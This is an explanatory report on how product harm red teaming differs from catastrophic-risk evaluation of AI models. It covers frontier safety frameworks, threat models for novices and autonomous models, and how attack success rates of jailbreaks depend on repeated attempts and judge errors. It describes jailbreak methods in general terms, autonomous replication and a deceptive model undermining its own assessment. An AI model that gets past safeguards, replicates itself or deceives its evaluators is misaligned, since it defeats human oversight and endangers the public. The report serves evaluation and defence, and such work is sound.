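# How product harm testing differs from catastrophic-risk evaluation of AI models

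## Where the two kinds of testing came from and the terms they use

Companies that build AI models test them for harm in two ways. Product harm testing checks for harm to users, third parties and the company itself in ordinary use or foreseeable abuse, such as a chatbot stereotyping an ethnic group or writing a scam letter on request. Catastrophic-risk evaluation checks for abilities that could contribute to mass casualties, comparable damage or a loss of human control, such as guiding an untrained person towards a biological weapon.

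When a model passes product harm testing with few failures, none of them grave, a release manager or a customer's risk officer may have to decide whether this is evidence that the model could not help to kill a great many people. Shared vocabulary makes the question harder, because both kinds of tester talk about "red teaming", "safeguards" and "high risk" but often mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, since teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs. That warning applies even to a team that was looking for the risk in question, and a team that tests a product may never have looked for it.

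### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century and to simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government during the Cold War. The red team played the Soviets and the blue team played the United States and its allies, according to Ray's 2024 article for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term. Their red teams attack their own organisation's systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and sometimes a blue team defends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending the practice to AI but left open what skills attacking an AI system would require.

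Microsoft's publications about its AI Red Team show how the practice changed. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 out of cybersecurity experts. According to the team's own account of its work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), it first looked for conventional security flaws and for ways to make older machine-learning models misclassify inputs. Meanwhile, according to Ray, Forough Poursabzi was leading Microsoft researchers who studied whether a generative model could harm people, even without an attacker, because of flaws its makers had overlooked. Security teams had never had to face that question. The two groups merged, and the larger team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

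After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, Microsoft's red team spent more and more of its effort on what the company calls "responsible AI" harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues list hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse content among them. The team defines these categories with the company's Office of Responsible AI, following an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, whose first version dates from 2019. Product harm testing therefore grew out of both software security and content policy. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, finds that the boundaries between red teaming, content moderation and algorithm auditing have blurred. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. In 2025 it ran more than 100 operations, according to Microsoft's *Responsible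 AI Transparency Report* (2026).

Red teaming methods changed when the work expanded to cover content. By August 2023, Microsoft was describing AI red teaming as an "umbrella term" for security and responsible AI work. Before Bing Chat launched, dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours probing it. They played ordinary users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can produce something vile even when the user means no harm. They also had to repeat their tests, because a generative model may refuse a request once and comply on the next attempt, whereas a conventional program gives the same output for the same input. A single trial is therefore weak evidence, which is one reason testers so often report product results as percentages.

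Many of those trials are attempts at a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that agreed to play a scammer after the testers assured it that nobody would be harmed.

A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use of a capability, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, or monitoring of accounts for abuse. Microsoft's tests of MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in autumn 2025, illustrate how product testers work with safeguards. The team first tested the model without filters and found that adversarial prompts could make it produce some harmful images. It then turned on classifiers that screen both the prompt and the finished image, tested again with its own collection of hostile prompts, added detectors for the cases that had slipped through, and ran a public benchmark.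 Finally, it ran a separate check on child safety. The model sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't asked for them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline", so the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some innocent images.

All of that concerns only what the product displays and how often, and leaves out what a person could then do with the output. That omission is sensible for an image generator, but a tester can just as easily make it with a language model that can provide a good deal of information about chemistry.

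Commercial pressure has the same effect. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points to the "enormous financial, reputational, and regulatory incentives" for companies to make their generative products safe, and adds that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. These motives do not make the findings wrong, but they probably draw attention to failures that a customer or journalist could reproduce in an afternoon, rather than to whether a model could help a would-be poisoner over several months.

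### From company promises to law

Catastrophic-risk evaluation is newer and grew out of company policy. In this report, a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued the first such framework on September 19, 2023, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that first version defined levels of capability, attached required protections to each, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed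 on December 18 with a trial version of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework requires more safeguards or a halt. For example, under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model rates "high" if it gives a person with a general scientific or technical education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Microsoft must then review the model further and add protections before release. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of requirement an if-then commitment.

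In that example, "meaningful help" means uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. If a student would finish two of five harmless laboratory tasks with textbooks and a search engine, and four with the model as well, the uplift is two tasks. The comparison matters because a model can produce alarming text without providing any uplift. If it repeats what any encyclopaedia has on nerve agents, a product tester may well record a failure, but Microsoft puts a model that offers only publicly available information on such weapons at the lowest of its four risk levels.

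Evaluators who want to know the most a model could do also need elicitation, which means trying to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or removal of refusals. They might connect the model to specialist software and have several copies divide up a task. Microsoft wants the resources used for elicitation to reflect what the attackers in its threat models could obtain. The MAI-Image-1 team also began with the filters off, but only to learn what the filters would have to catch. Elicitation goes further because the evaluator tries to make the model better at the dangerous task.

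A published framework does not guarantee that any of this happens. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds and seven contained provisions on elicitation. A framework's title also doesn't establish which kind of testing it involves. The framework from Cohere, a developer of language models, covers the generation of insecure code and outputs that lead to unlawful discrimination, which are product harms as defined here.

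The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026 and amended it three times by the end of May, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. One of the spring amendments revised a threshold, so a statement that a model fell "below the threshold" means little without the version number. OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate document, with the same name as Microsoft's framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements.

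Those requirements come mainly from California, the European Union and New York. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for all three regimes, which have since influenced those frameworks. When Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, it cited the European code and both state laws as reasons. Its changes included adding loss of control and harmful manipulation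 to the capabilities it tracks.

Legal backing does not prove that the evaluations are sound. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too soon to say what effect the laws would have, and they found little outside checking of whether companies follow their frameworks.

### Two programmes in one company

Some companies run both kinds of testing, and Microsoft has published how it separates them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025, covers threats to national security and large-scale risks to public safety. It tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with highly disruptive cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's general AI governance programme handles all other risks, including what the company calls "more culturally contextual risks". Microsoft reasons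 that harms such as bias depend heavily on who uses a system and for what, and on laws and norms that vary by region, so testing the model alone can catch only part of them. It therefore passes information about these remaining risks to the businesses that build on its models, and expects them to do further testing.

This line depends more on scale than on subject matter. For example, the red team's automated scammer used persuasion in a way that could have exposed victims to financial loss and identity theft, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a responsible AI harm. Under its frontier framework, Microsoft tracks a model's ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs "at scale", which may well be the same skill in wider use. Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for manipulation. It is still researching how to evaluate models for this ability before release, and in the meantime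 it also forbids customers to use its services for manipulation.

The general programme applies to every model that Microsoft develops or deploys, while the frontier framework applies only to the most advanced. The company identifies these with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. It assumes that a model weak in all of these is unlikely to be dangerous in the five tracked ways. It runs the benchmarks during a model's initial training and at later stages up to release, and repeats them at least every six months. Only a model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment, in which evaluators rate it low, medium, high or critical on a tracked capability. A model rated low or medium may go on sale under the general programme's ordinary rules.

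Someone who has only the product results for a Microsoft model therefore can't tell whether the model fell outside the frontier screening, was screened and found too weak to need a closer look, or was assessed more deeply in another document.

The term "red team" doesn't show which kind of testing a model went through either, because the frontier framework relies on red teaming just as the general programme does. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a post from July 2026, describes work that now extends past content safety to misuse and alignment failures, in which a model pursues something other than what its makers intended. Microsoft says it also worked over the past year with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in grave risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A red-team report from the company could therefore concern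 insults, stolen data or nerve agents, so the reader has to check which harm the testers were trying to cause and whom they were pretending to be.

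## How to write down the threat model behind each test

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm, with what access and resources, by what steps, and to whom. Every safety test depends on one, even if the testers didn't write it down. For example, someone who sends a chatbot a thousand harmful requests and counts the harmful answers is assuming something about who is asking, how hard they try, and who gets hurt. If two tests depend on different assumptions, a good result on one may be weak evidence about the other.

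Published schemes differ in what they require testers to write down. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) defines a threat model by the risks under evaluation and by what an attacker knows and can do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) starts from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Test scores alone don't answer that question. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached a warning zone for biological and chemical risks, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to claim anything further.

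To compare a product test with a catastrophic-risk evaluation, it helps to fill in nine fields for each:

- Actor: the person, group or program whose behaviour leads to the harm.
- Intent: what the actor is trying to do, which may be entirely innocent.
- Skill: what the actor already knows and can do.
- Access: which version of the model the actor can reach, with which safeguards and tools, and what money and equipment the actor has besides.
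- Attempts: how many times the actor can try.
- Steps: everything that has to go right between the model's output and the harm.
- Victim: who suffers.
- Size of harm: how bad it is, and for how many people.
- Baseline: what the actor could do without the model.

### Two product tests at Microsoft

Microsoft's red team records five things about each operation, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The tactics, techniques and procedures describe how the team carried out the attack, from the broad stages down to steps that a colleague could repeat. The weakness is the flaw that made the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows. The team recommends starting with the impact and working backwards, because testers who start with a clever attack may never connect it to a harm that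 anyone would suffer.

Most of this vocabulary comes from computer security, but the actor doesn't have to be an attacker. In one case the system was a chatbot and the actor was a user in distress. The testers held long conversations with the chatbot, playing people in trouble, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice and someone who spoke of self-harm. They recorded the weakness as improper safety training and the impact as possible damage to the user's mental health. The form also has an entry for "defense evasion", a term left over from security work that doesn't apply to a grieving user.

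In the nine fields, this actor is also the victim, and has no hostile intent, no special skill and no access beyond an ordinary chat window. There are very few steps between a bad reply and the harm, though the damage may build up over a conversation. The severity depends on the person, so the team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that sort the possible harms by severity. None of the five headings covers the baseline, which is what the same person would have read or heard elsewhere.

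Another case concerned an average user of a text-to-image generator who just wants a picture. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without mentioning gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was content that could reinforce stereotypes.

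The testers needed many samples because this kind of bias shows only in the proportions, and a single picture of a female secretary with a male boss can't establish it. If 48 of the 50 images had that pairing (an invented figure), the testers would have a finding. They repeated the prompt to measure a tendency, whereas an attacker repeats a request hoping that one reply gets through. The "attempts" field should therefore show how often the actor would try, and the testers' sample size should be noted separately.

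Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish between an adversarial user, who tries to defeat the safeguards, and a benign user, who encounters harmful content by accident. Even when the content is identical, they consider the benign user's case "probably worse". They argue this only briefly, but their cases suggest two reasons. A suicidal user whose chatbot encourages self-harm has no warning and may act on the reply, unlike someone who deliberately coaxed the chatbot into giving it. A failure that needs no effort is also likely to happen more often, since any customer can trigger it. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research nonetheless assumes an attacker.

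For a mass-casualty weapon, the ranking is probably reversed. A chemistry student who comes across a dangerous passage while revising for an exam will most likely close the window. The same passage matters far more in the hands of someone who has been looking for it. A severity judgement that makes sense for a consumer chatbot can therefore mislead when applied to weapons.

### A novice who wants to kill many people

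Microsoft's frontier framework uses a different form, with risk models that cover specific scenarios, threat actors, the ways a model could raise or lower the risk, technical bottlenecks, and how severe and how likely the outcome is. A bottleneck is a step that usually stops people who attempt the whole task. Microsoft uses bottlenecks to rule out some scenarios early, then uses the remaining scenarios to direct its deeper tests. The red team's five headings don't include bottlenecks, which a test of offensive pictures doesn't need.

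The fullest public guidance on such threat models comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidance describes what member companies do or agree on, so it is better evidence of common practice than of whether that practice is good enough. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says analysts can start with a catastrophe and look for ways AI might help cause it, or start with a model's abilities and work out how people might misuse them. Good threat modelling usually does both. The result should be a detailed scenario that specifies the adversary, the tasks, the abilities the adversary would draw on and any other tools involved. In a February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Forum adds that analysts should state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources,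 and map each threat to the relevant tests.

The actor in most biological scenarios is a novice, a person without expert training in the relevant field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says its members' frameworks share a concern that a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. That wording covers the actor, the skill, the task and the baseline, but it leaves each company to judge what counts as "significantly", as the Forum admits.

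Companies define the attacker and the baseline for comparison differently. In the policy Anthropic had in force in May 2025, the attacker had a basic background in science or engineering, funding, full access to the model and up to a year to work, and the baseline was the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's novice was anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline was the tools of 2021. The word "novice" may therefore refer to people with different starting points in different companies' results.

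For the "steps" field, the Forum recommends testing whether a model does much better than other resources at general tasks: judging ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, designing a weapon and troubleshooting procedures, releasing the weapon, and carrying out biological research without supervision. The Forum points out that even a model that does well at these may not be enough for an attack, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, and protections unrelated to AI may stop them. It therefore treats its common threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

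The scenario has to be narrow enough to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes help with building a weapon from help with stealing one, since the two need different evaluations. The size of the harm is harder to settle. The Forum's report on thresholds gives no standard figure, referring only to severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

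The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists several possible actors, including novices, experts with or without state backing, and AI systems that carry out parts of the work themselves. An expert may gain nothing from explanations that would greatly improve a novice's chances, but gain a lot from faster design work. Evidence that a model can't help a novice is therefore not evidence that it can't help an expert, so an evaluator needs a separate threat model for each.

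### When the model is the actor

Catastrophic-risk evaluators also worry about a model that acts on its own, in which case the actor in the threat model is the system under test. Microsoft describes loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so far that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. One ability that could contribute is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. This ability needs its own tests.

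Several fields are harder to fill in when the AI model itself may cause the harm. The novice scenario assumes that the person wants to kill, but a model might cause damage while pursuing a goal that emerged in training, or simply while carrying out a badly worded instruction. An evaluator can leave intent open and first find out what the model can do. Skill was background information for the novice, but for the model it is the main thing to measure. Access means the tools, passwords and network connections that people have given the model, plus any others it could obtain.

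The baseline changes most because the model is the only actor in this scenario. The novice could still use a search engine without the model, but removing the model here leaves no actor to compare against. Useful comparisons would be with an earlier model or with the same model under tighter permissions.

Threats also differ in when they arise. The Frontier Model Forum explains in its report on capability assessments that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available. But an autonomous model might do something unexpected inside the developer's own test environment, and a deceptive one might undermine the assessment, so testing just before release, as is normal for a product, could be too late.

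Evaluators have less to go on for this threat model than for the novice. Product red teaming has no settled method for it. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed how to probe models for persuasion, deception and replication among their open questions. Microsoft's frontier framework sets no risk levels for loss of control or manipulation. Microsoft has since reported new threat-modelling techniques for AI agents and workshops on them for more than 3,000 of its engineers.

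*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes loss of control as one of the hardest frontier risks to analyse concretely, partly because definitions vary widely. Some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page has a technical report on cyber risks and several briefs on biology, but nothing devoted to replication or loss of control. The closest are briefs on securing AI agents and on monitoring models' written reasoning.

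### The four threat models side by side

The entries for the novice and the autonomous model below combine guidance from several sources, and a real evaluation would need a narrower scenario.

| Field | Distressed chatbot user | User of an image generator | Novice seeking a mass-casualty weapon | Model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person in distress | An average user | One person or a small group | The system under test |
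| Intent | To find support or advice | To get a picture | To kill many people | Unknown; perhaps only to finish a task |
| Skill | None needed | None needed | Basic science, no expertise in the field | What the evaluator is measuring |
| Access | The chatbot as sold | The generator as sold | The model, tools and any jailbreaks or modifications within the actor's means | Tools and permissions that people granted, plus any the model can obtain |
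| Attempts | Several long conversations; no count published | Ordinary use; the testers took 50 samples per prompt | As many as months of work allow | As many as time and computing power allow |
| Steps | Few or none after the reply | None for each image; bias shows over many | A long chain, including physical work | A long chain of actions, with little or no human help |
| Victim | The user | People whom the images stereotype | The public | The developer, outsiders or society at large |
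| Size of harm | Possibly grave for one person, and repeated across users | Slight per image, spread over many viewers | Mass casualties | From a contained incident to lasting loss of control |
| Baseline | Not recorded | Not recorded | The same person with other resources | An earlier model, or the same one with fewer permissions |

The differences in steps, baseline and access do most to limit what a product result can show about catastrophic risk.

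### One answer or a chain of steps

In both Microsoft cases, the output is itself harmful or leads to harm soon after. When a novice is trying to finish a project, a model's answers matter only if they get the novice past steps that would otherwise end it.

How much a model raises the chance of success depends on which steps it helps with. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has four steps, and a novice working alone has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three and a 10% chance of completing the fourth. If the chances are independent, the novice has about a 7% chance of finishing the project (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). A model that makes the three easy steps certain raises this to 10%. A model that only helps with the hard step, raising its chance from 10% to 50%, raises the total to about 36%.

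A product test that counts harmful answers might find three from the first model and one from the second, although the second is far more dangerous. It might even miss that one, because advice on why an experiment keeps failing can look like ordinary laboratory support to a judge who sees only a single answer.

The problem is worse with agents, which are models that work through software tools, because the warning signs may be spread across many tool calls, pieces of code and requests for data, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in its brief on agents and biological tools. A tester who reads one prompt and one response at a time could find each pair harmless.

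One weakness of bottleneck tests is that the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. The Forum's report on capability assessments gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new threats but still helps an attacker in a way nobody evaluated. It also warns that an attacker could combine two models that fail at different steps. For these reasons, some evaluators simulate a large part of the scenario, with one group of novices using the model and another working without it.

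### Total harm or added harm

Product testers usually count all the harm in an output. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the company can't defend the output by saying that the user could have found the same words on an internet forum. Its product generated them, and the user may not have looked anywhere else.

A catastrophic-risk evaluator subtracts the baseline to measure uplift. Verma and colleagues accept that product-style red teaming sometimes needs a comparison with online search too, but they treat it as a refinement.

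Ahmad and colleagues' list of sample questions for OpenAI's red teamers covers both product harm testing and catastrophic-risk evaluation. For violence and self-harm, the testers ask whether the model refuses. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, they ask where the model's abilities change the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved. Counting refusals can answer only the first question, because the second requires a comparison with what people could do before.

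The choice of baseline can also hide a danger. Suppose novices complete 10% of a harmless practice task with the resources of 2023, and each of four successive models adds five percentage points to the previous model's result. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the novices have gone from 10% to 30%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Comparing every model with the resources of one fixed year avoids the problem, but those resources become less like what a real attacker has as time passes. Readers need to know the baseline year to interpret the size of an uplift result.

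### The product on sale or the model's full ability

A product test should normally run on the version customers use, including its filters and monitoring. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only tests after release fully reflect the safeguards in place, though by then users already have access. If the product refuses to encourage a distressed user to self-harm, it hardly matters to that user whether the underlying model could have done so without the safeguards.

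For the novice it does matter, because a refusal is weak evidence of what a model can do. A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can get the same perfect score as one that knows a great deal but declines to discuss it. The second becomes dangerous if an attacker gets past the refusals, or if someone steals the model and retrains it, so catastrophic-risk evaluators need elicitation to tell the two apart.

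Switching off the safeguards isn't enough to reveal full ability, either. According to Ahmad and colleagues, early versions of a model that have had only the initial stage of training tend to be harder to use and less helpful, so testing them may understate what the finished model can do. Like Microsoft, the Forum recommends matching the testing effort to the actor. An unsophisticated attacker might have common jailbreaks and off-the-shelf tools, while a well-resourced one might be able to remove the restrictions altogether. A test result doesn't cover attackers who can put in more effort than the testers did.

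### Model M, an invented example

Model M is an invented language model whose maker has published a product report. The testers used 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of ten categories, and sent each prompt once to the product as customers would get it. A judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack) found 20 successes, six of them in the weapons category.

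The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a test set's harmful goals for which the judge counted the attack as successful. Model M's ASR is 2% overall (20 of 1,000) and 6% in the weapons category (6 of 100). These figures are less reliable than they look because the test tried each prompt only once.

The nine fields show whom the test imitated. The actor is someone who types a harmful request and gives up after one reply. The access is the ordinary product, and the only step is getting the answer. The category names roughly indicate the victims and the size of the harm. The report omits the actor's skill and the baseline.

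A novice who wanted a mass-casualty weapon would behave differently, rephrasing the question, coming back the next day, breaking the problem into smaller questions and perhaps looking for a jailbreak. If all six weapons successes repeat what is in an encyclopaedia, they remove none of the novice's bottlenecks. But if one of them solves a problem that would have stopped the novice, it matters more than the other 19 successes together, even though the 2% would be the same in either case.

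The 94 failures in the weapons category are just as hard to interpret. Model M may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have tried to help and got it wrong. Only a wrong answer is direct evidence of limited ability, and even then another attempt might go better. The test also leaves out the threat of a model acting on its own, because it collected 1,000 single replies and gave Model M no tools or time to act.

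A risk officer with this report should therefore ask Model M's maker for the six weapons answers, have someone who knows the field read them, and ask the maker why each of the other 94 attempts failed.

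## How to read an attack success rate

Model M's ASR of 2% means that 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts succeeded. Two careful teams could test the same model and correctly report 2% and 64% because they tried each prompt a different number of times. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that ASRs often don't support the conclusions people draw from comparing them. Their examples come from academic studies of jailbreaking, but the reasoning applies equally to a company's product report.

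### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, much as the survival rate among patients in a trial is an estimate for everyone with the disease. It estimates the attack success probability, which is the chance that an attacker working in a certain way will achieve a harmful goal of a certain kind. That chance has a definite value only once the testers have settled four things:

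- Success criteria: the rule for deciding whether a response to a given request really is harmful.
- Distribution of goals: the range of harmful requests that the testers care about, and how common each kind is.
- Attack conditions: what the attacker knows and can use, including any jailbreak, the version of the model and its settings.
- Combining rule: whether a goal counts as met only if a single attempt succeeds, or if any one of several does.

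Let P be a harmful request drawn from the distribution of goals, and let R be the system's response under the attack conditions. Let s(R, P) equal 1 if R meets the success criteria for P, and 0 otherwise. With one attempt per goal, the attack success probability α is the probability that s(R, P) = 1. With K attempts per goal, α is the probability that s equals 1 for at least one of the K responses.

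Testers can't calculate α exactly because they don't have every possible request or a perfect rule for recognising harm. They use a list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of s. The resulting ASR can mislead if the testers estimated α badly or chose a different α from the one the reader cares about.

Despite its name, an ASR measures the share of goals met rather than the share of attacks that worked. Suppose a tester has ten harmful goals and tries 100 attacks for each. One attack succeeds for each of nine goals, and none succeeds for the tenth. Nine of the 1,000 attacks worked, or 0.9%, but the ASR is 90% if one success is enough to meet a goal. Model M's testers tried one attack per prompt, so the two rates are the same.

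### One try or 392

The number of attempts can affect an attack success rate more than the quality of the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their new jailbreaking method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The new method had an attack success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31, and Huang and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective.

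Researchers testing the new method collected 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The old method refined its prompt over 500 steps and then got a single response. If a prompt has just a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 392 attempts will produce at least one about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't establish that.

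They then repeated part of the experiment with equal numbers of attempts. The new method relied on varying the model's settings, including temperature, which controls how random its answers are. With one attempt per prompt, the ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting. With 49 attempts, it rose as the answers became more random. Greater randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance of success to a slight one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

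The same team also tested harmful prompts without a jailbreak. They took 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone who just repeats a request may do about as well as someone skilled at jailbreaking, at least against an old model like this.

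For Model M, the effect of repetition depends on how its weakness is spread over the prompts. If a prompt has probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Three invented patterns all give the published 2% on a single try:

| How the weakness is spread | ASR with 1 try | ASR with 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
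| Every prompt has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| 200 prompts have a 10% chance, the other 800 none | 2% | 20% |
| 20 prompts succeed every time, the other 980 never | 2% | 2% |

Under the first pattern, a patient attacker would be a serious concern. The third would mean that Model M has 20 specific weaknesses, which its maker could probably find and fix. The published report is consistent with both patterns, and only repeated runs of each prompt would tell them apart. Even then, the formula is a simplification, because real attackers learn from refusals and change their wording, which can raise their chances. A provider that bans abusive accounts may also stop them long before the fiftieth try.

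### Harmful prompts that aren't harmful

An ASR also depends on what the testers asked for. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to break the usage policies of large AI providers, in 16 categories. Even without a jailbreak and with one attempt each, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. The rate reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

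Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many asked for nothing objectionable, such as tips for using adult dating apps or an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had presented a success rate of over 80% in this category as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules, but many of the responses counted as successes may have been proper answers.

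Weapons prompts can have the same defect. A question about how inspectors verified the destruction of a country's chemical weapons is about weapons, but the answer is in a good history book. If half of Model M's 100 weapons prompts were like this, the 6% would come from a much easier test than the category's name suggests. The maker may have good reason not to publish the prompts, but a risk officer can ask for a specialist to inspect them.

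### Mistakes by the judge

Two error rates describe how reliable a judge is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. For one attempt per prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that testers should expect on average:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. In their example, two systems are equally safe, each with a true attack success probability of 0.5, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. One system still gets an ASR of 0.60 and the other 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's real successes and flags 30% of its safe answers, but catches only 76% and flags 16% for the second. A reader couldn't detect this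 problem from the judge's overall accuracy alone.

Real judges differ by even more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored a jailbreak with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Claude Haiku looked safer under the first judge and less safe under the second. Neither judge is necessarily right. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack, and publishing them.

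False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as in Model M's case. Suppose its judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1.5% of safe answers. Setting the expected ASR to 2% gives 0.02 = 0.9α + 0.015(1 − α), so the true success rate α is about 0.6%. Out of 1,000 prompts, about six really succeeded. The judge caught about five of them and wrongly flagged about 15 safe answers.

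The correction affects some of the ten categories much more than others. If the error rates are the same in every category, the judge should raise 13 or 14 false alarms on the 900 prompts outside the weapons category. It flagged 14 answers there, so those categories may contain hardly any real failures. On the 100 weapons prompts, it should raise only one or two false alarms, and it flagged six answers. The correction therefore cuts the overall rate by more than two-thirds but lowers the weapons rate only from 6% to about 5%, which leaves nearly all the real failures in the category that matters most.

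The error rates probably differ between types of content, though. A judge that easily recognises an insult may be unable to distinguish a dangerous paragraph of chemistry from a harmless one. The practical answer is for someone competent in the subject to read all 20 flagged answers, and a random sample of the other 980 to look for successes that the judge missed.

### Six successes in 100

Even with a perfect judge, six successes in 100 prompts gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%, which means that true rates across that range are reasonably compatible with the result. If the next version of Model M had three successes in 100, its maker couldn't fairly claim an improvement, because a difference of that size could easily be luck. Zero successes wouldn't prove much either, because a model with a true rate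 of 3% would still have none in 100 prompts about one time in twenty.

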